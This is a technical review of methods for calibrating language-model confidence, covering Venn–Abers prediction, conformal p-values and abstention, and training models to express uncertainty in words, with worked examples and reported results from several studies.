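Venn–Abers prediction turns a model's score into a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. Its guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, relies on exchangeability. The method uses isotonic regression, which fits probabilities as closely as possible to the observed labels while never letting the probability fall as the score rises. The fit is a step function, and the height of each step is the share of "yes" labels among the examples on it.

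The right answer to a new question is unknown, so the method fits a staircase twice, once with the question added to the calibration set labelled "no" and once with it labelled "yes". The table shows this for ten calibration questions and a new one with a score of 0.75.

| Score | Right answer | Fit if the new answer is "no" | Fit if the new answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | 0 | 0 |
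| 0.20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | No | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **0.75** | **Unknown** | **0.50** | **0.75** |
| 0.80 | No | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The two probabilities of "yes" are $p_0 = 0.50$ and $p_1 = 0.75$. If the right answer is "yes", the last column uses only correct labels. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the four on its step, and three of these have the answer "yes", so 0.75 is the correct rate. If the right answer is "no", the same reasoning gives 0.50. One of the two numbers is therefore perfectly calibrated, but the user does not know which. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) proves this and shows that Venn prediction, the more general method behind it, is essentially the only way to get such a guarantee.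 *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the guarantee for a finite calibration set is marginal, like conformal coverage.

Most users want one number. The usual way to merge the two is to choose the $p$ that keeps the worst possible regret as small as possible, where regret is the extra log loss compared with having used the calibrated number. If the answer is "yes", the regret is $\log(p_1/p)$, and if it is "no", it is $\log\bigl((1-p_0)/(1-p)\bigr)$. Setting these equal gives

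$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

In the example this is 0.75/1.25, or 0.60. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives another formula that does the same for squared error. It simplifies to $p_1 - (p_1^2 - p_0^2)/2$, which is 0.594 in the example. The guarantee does not carry over to either merged number, but this matters little when the calibration set is large and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are close.

### The test on Llama 2

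Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied the method to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They used 12,697 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, each with a Wikipedia passage, and set aside a fifth of them for calibration. The score was the probability of "Yes" as the first token of the reply. They calculated it with a softmax over the whole vocabulary and again with a softmax over just "Yes" and "No". They also tried two pairs of "Yes" and "No" tokens, because Llama 2's vocabulary has separate entries for "Yes" at the start of a word and elsewhere.

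Without Venn–Abers, the expected calibration error (ECE) depended heavily on the temperature. For the start-of-word tokens, the whole-vocabulary softmax had its lowest ECE at a temperature of about 1.8, and the ECE rose quickly on either side. The two-token softmax had its lowest ECE at about 33. For the other pair of tokens, the whole-vocabulary softmax had a high ECE at every temperature. With Venn–Abers, the ECE was low in all these cases, except at temperatures below 1. Venn–Abers hardly changed how well the scores separated "yes" from "no" questions.

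Giovannotti and Gammerman conclude that Venn–Abers beats temperature scaling. The evidence is strongest for the whole-vocabulary scores, which no temperature could calibrate. Sensitivity to temperature matters less than it seems to, because temperature scaling chooses the temperature on held-out data. Venn–Abers is stable partly because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, and changing the temperature of a two-token softmax doesn't change that order. The poor results at low temperatures may come from rounding, which makes many scores near 0 and 1 indistinguishable.

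The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ shows how precisely the calibration data determine the probability, which a single probability can't show. In an example from the slides *Calibrated LLMs for Binary QA* (2024), the question is whether the band System of a Down has two singers, and the passage lists one member as lead vocalist and another as backing vocalist. The two probabilities of "yes" are 0.493 and 0.507, which merge to 0.5. The calibration data determine the probability almost exactly, even though "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A pair such as 0.2 and 0.8 would also merge to 0.5, but would mean that there were too few similar scores to estimate the probability. Dirichlet concentration is supposed to capture this difference, but usually doesn't.

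No test of Venn–Abers on a newer language model appears to exist. The method handles only two outcomes, but it could still calibrate any confidence score for free text if the outcome is whether the answer is correct. Someone would have to mark the calibration answers as right or wrong, and any mistakes in the marking would carry over into the calibrated probabilities.

### Conformal p-values as confidence

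Conformal prediction can also give each candidate answer a number directly, called a p-value. This is the share of calibration examples, counting the new one, whose nonconformity score is at least as high as the candidate's. A low p-value means the candidate fits worse than nearly all the correct answers in the calibration set. The conformal set at error rate $\alpha$ contains every candidate with a p-value above $\alpha$.

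Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, report two summaries of these p-values. Credibility is the highest p-value, and confidence is one minus the second highest. If "yes" has a p-value of 0.62 and "no" has 0.08, credibility is 0.62 and confidence is 0.92. Low credibility is a sign that no candidate fits well, which softmax probabilities cannot show because they always add up to one.

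The name "confidence" is misleading, because 0.92 is not the probability that "yes" is right. It is the highest coverage level at which the set still contains only one answer. When the top answer is wrong, the true answer's p-value is at most one minus the confidence, and this leads to the bound

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\text{top answer wrong and confidence} \ge 1 - \alpha\bigr) \le \alpha$$

The bound limits the probability that an answer both reaches a given confidence and is wrong. For a confidence of 0.92, this can happen on up to 8% of all questions. If only 10% of questions reach that confidence, as many as 80% of the answers to them could be wrong.

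Vellore and Jha's method, CONFIDE, computes nonconformity from a network's hidden states by dividing the average distance to the nearest training examples of the candidate's class by the average distance to the nearest examples of other classes. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with 4 to 355 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards and do not generate text. On BoolQ, the smallest model correctly answered 26.8% of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", but its average confidence on them was 0.865, nearly as high as the 0.894 on questions whose answer was "true".

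This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a calibrated model can also do badly on the rarer of two answers. But the model still seems overconfident, because its average confidence over all questions must lie between 0.865 and 0.894, while even the next larger model answered only about 73% of BoolQ questions correctly. Calibrating each class separately improved coverage of the "false" class but did not fully restore it. If the calibration and test examples were exchangeable, this correction should have guaranteed coverage for each class, so the two sets probably differed in some way.

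### Conformal abstention

A user who sees only the answers a system chooses to give needs to know how often those answers are right. A 2024 method limits the probability, across all questions, that the system answers and is wrong. At a limit of 10%, a system that answers only a fifth of the questions could get half of its answers wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead aims for a guarantee on the probability that the system is right when it answers.

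Each answer gets an uncertainty score. The simplest is perplexity, the inverse of the average probability per token. The user chooses what share of questions the system should answer, $1 - \alpha$, and the conformal quantile of the calibration scores gives the threshold above which it says "I don't know". If $c$ of the $n$ calibration answers are right, and $k$ of these fall below the threshold, the bound is

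$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \text{answers}) \ge \frac{k/(c+1)}{1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The first numerator is a lower bound on the chance that a right answer passes the threshold, the denominator is an upper bound on the chance that any answer passes, and $c/n$ is the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 400 of 999 calibration questions, and its user wants it to answer half of all questions. If 300 of the 500 answers that pass are right, the bound is 59.8%, almost the same as the 60% you get by dividing 300 by 500.

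The bound treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a finite-sample guarantee. With 100 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy will often be 45% or more by chance, which would raise the bound by an eighth. A binomial test like the one in Learn-then-Test would account for this sampling error. The observed rates in Xu and colleagues' experiments exceeded the bound, as one would expect if the calibration set was large enough.

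The bound holds for any score, but it is higher when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues compute their score from the model's hidden states. They look at the feed-forward layers, which earlier work links to stored facts, and measure how much each layer contributes to a token's internal vector, how far it turns that vector, and how closely the vector points in the direction typical of correct answers. A small classifier combines these measurements with the token probability. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing Gemma 3 4B's right answers from its wrong ones.

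| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Model's own true-or-false judgement | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Simple Questions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The new score has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled questions that made up 80% of each dataset, while perplexity and semantic entropy (the spread of sampled answers over different meanings) need no labels. Accuracy among the answers given averaged 75.0% with the new score, the highest of all the methods.

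### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Saying "I don't know" or deleting a claim discards whatever the model does know. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, instead replace an uncertain claim with a vaguer one, which Mohri and Hashimoto did not try. When a model is unsure whether the largest US city is Los Angeles or New York, their system can answer that it is a coastal city.

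The system draws 100 answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It starts a set with the most common answer and adds groups in order of similarity, not frequency. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016 even if 2016 is more frequent, because "around 2020" is easier to express than "2020 or 2016". At each stage, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others. The prompt presents the answers in the set as the beliefs of an error-prone agent, because GPT-4o otherwise tended to ignore those it recognized as false. In a manual check of 53 claims, an annotator judged that 91% of the answers in a set fitted its claim, and 81% of the answers that fitted a claim were in its set.

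The only adjustable setting is how many of the 100 samples the claim has to cover. Learn-then-Test sets it using calibration questions, so that the share of false claims stays below a limit with high probability. This method suits the task because a vaguer claim can be false when a more specific one is true. GPT-4o sometimes writes a claim for a larger set of samples that doesn't follow from its claim for a smaller set.

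Jiang and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and Natural Questions. The share of true claims stayed close to the guaranteed level on both, so the system was not meeting the guarantee with trivial statements. On SimpleQA, it gave more true answers than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% right, by being less specific. A vaguer claim can be true even when the model's most common answer is wrong. For example, when asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, Llama most often answered Kyiv, which is wrong. The claim that Litman was born in a cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine was also wrong, but dropping the region made it true.

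On SimpleQA the system also did much better than a baseline that abstains when too few samples agree. The comparison matched, for example, a claim that covers 40% of the samples with abstaining on 40% of the questions, but a reader may not consider losing detail equal to losing an answer. The judge also accepted any relevant claim consistent with the reference answer, so a very vague claim plays much the same role as an empty answer in claim deletion. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how surprising each claim was given the question, as an estimate of its information content. The estimate fell steadily as the required coverage rose. When they simply asked Llama to be vaguer, it quickly fell back on uninformative statements.

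The full procedure takes a lot of computation, so they also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of the rewritten claims. This model rewrites a claim in one step to match a requested confidence level, from "guess" to "certain". On claims from biographies, a larger share of its statements were supported at higher levels, a pattern the original Llama did not consistently show. The conformal guarantee does not extend to this model, because nobody calibrated its output on biographies.

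### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to put its confidence into words in long answers, without any conformal step. They call a text linguistically calibrated if people who read it can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first sampled several paragraphs on a topic, had another model summarize them with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance", and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second model acting as the reader. The reward was the log of the probability this reader assigned to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factuality, at similar accuracy, and this result carried over to biographies.

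*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method for short answers. It samples 100 answers per question and takes the share that agree. Isotonic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, turns this share into a probability of being right. The method converts that probability into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tunes the model to give its answer together with the phrase. The table compares the result with asking the original model for its confidence, and with calibrated token probabilities. The last column covers answers with high or very high confidence.

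| Model and questions | AUROC, asked | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, asked | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy when confident, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 61% | 53% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 69% | 65% | 83% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 64% | 60% | 77% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 72% | 71% | 80% |

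The trained models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and it required only one reply per question. Simply asking a model for its confidence was almost useless. On SocialIQA, Llama was right 68% of the time at its lowest stated confidence and 65% at its highest. Hager and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small, but Llama lost eight points on MMLU, which is substantial. The method also needs calibration questions the model has not already seen. With FLAN-T5, whose earlier training included the calibration questions, token probabilities gave a better AUROC than the trained phrases, 0.89 against 0.87.

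### Faithful or accurate

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead want the wording to match how consistently the model gives an answer, whether or not the answer is true. They measure confidence in a claim as the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, added a hedge that matches the confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. The method does not require knowing the correct answers.

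The faithfulness score is based on the average gap between a claim's confidence and how sure its wording sounds, with equal weight given to each level of confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means no relation between the two. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 on PopQA originally, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The gains were similar on two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points.

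A stated confidence can be faithful or calibrated without being both. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 of 100 samples, the faithful wording is "certain", but the calibrated wording is "likely" if answers with that much agreement are right only 60% of the time. OLMo 2 13B answers about 24% of PopQA questions correctly, so attaching "unlikely" to every answer would be roughly calibrated but would not reflect how consistent the model is on each question. The two goals largely coincide for base models that are semantically calibrated, but often diverge after preference training. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong.

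On PopQA, the faithful hedges happen to be fairly realistic on average. The trained OLMo called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the questions and "certain" on only 2%. "Impossible" is a strange word for an answer the model has just given, but taking the midpoint of each hedge's range gives an average confidence of about 29%, compared with an accuracy of 22%. This comparison doesn't show whether each individual phrase is accurate.

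Neither kind of training guarantees that answers given with a particular phrase will be right at the intended rate on new questions, but a held-out test can estimate the actual rate. Suppose a model says "likely" on 200 held-out questions and is right on 120 of them. Counting the next "likely" answer first as wrong and then as right gives 120/201 and 121/201, or 59.7% and 60.2%. This is a simple form of Venn prediction, with the model's phrases in place of the steps of the staircase, so it has the same guarantee under exchangeability. A user can then read "likely" as about 60%, even if the model was trained to use the word for a different probability.
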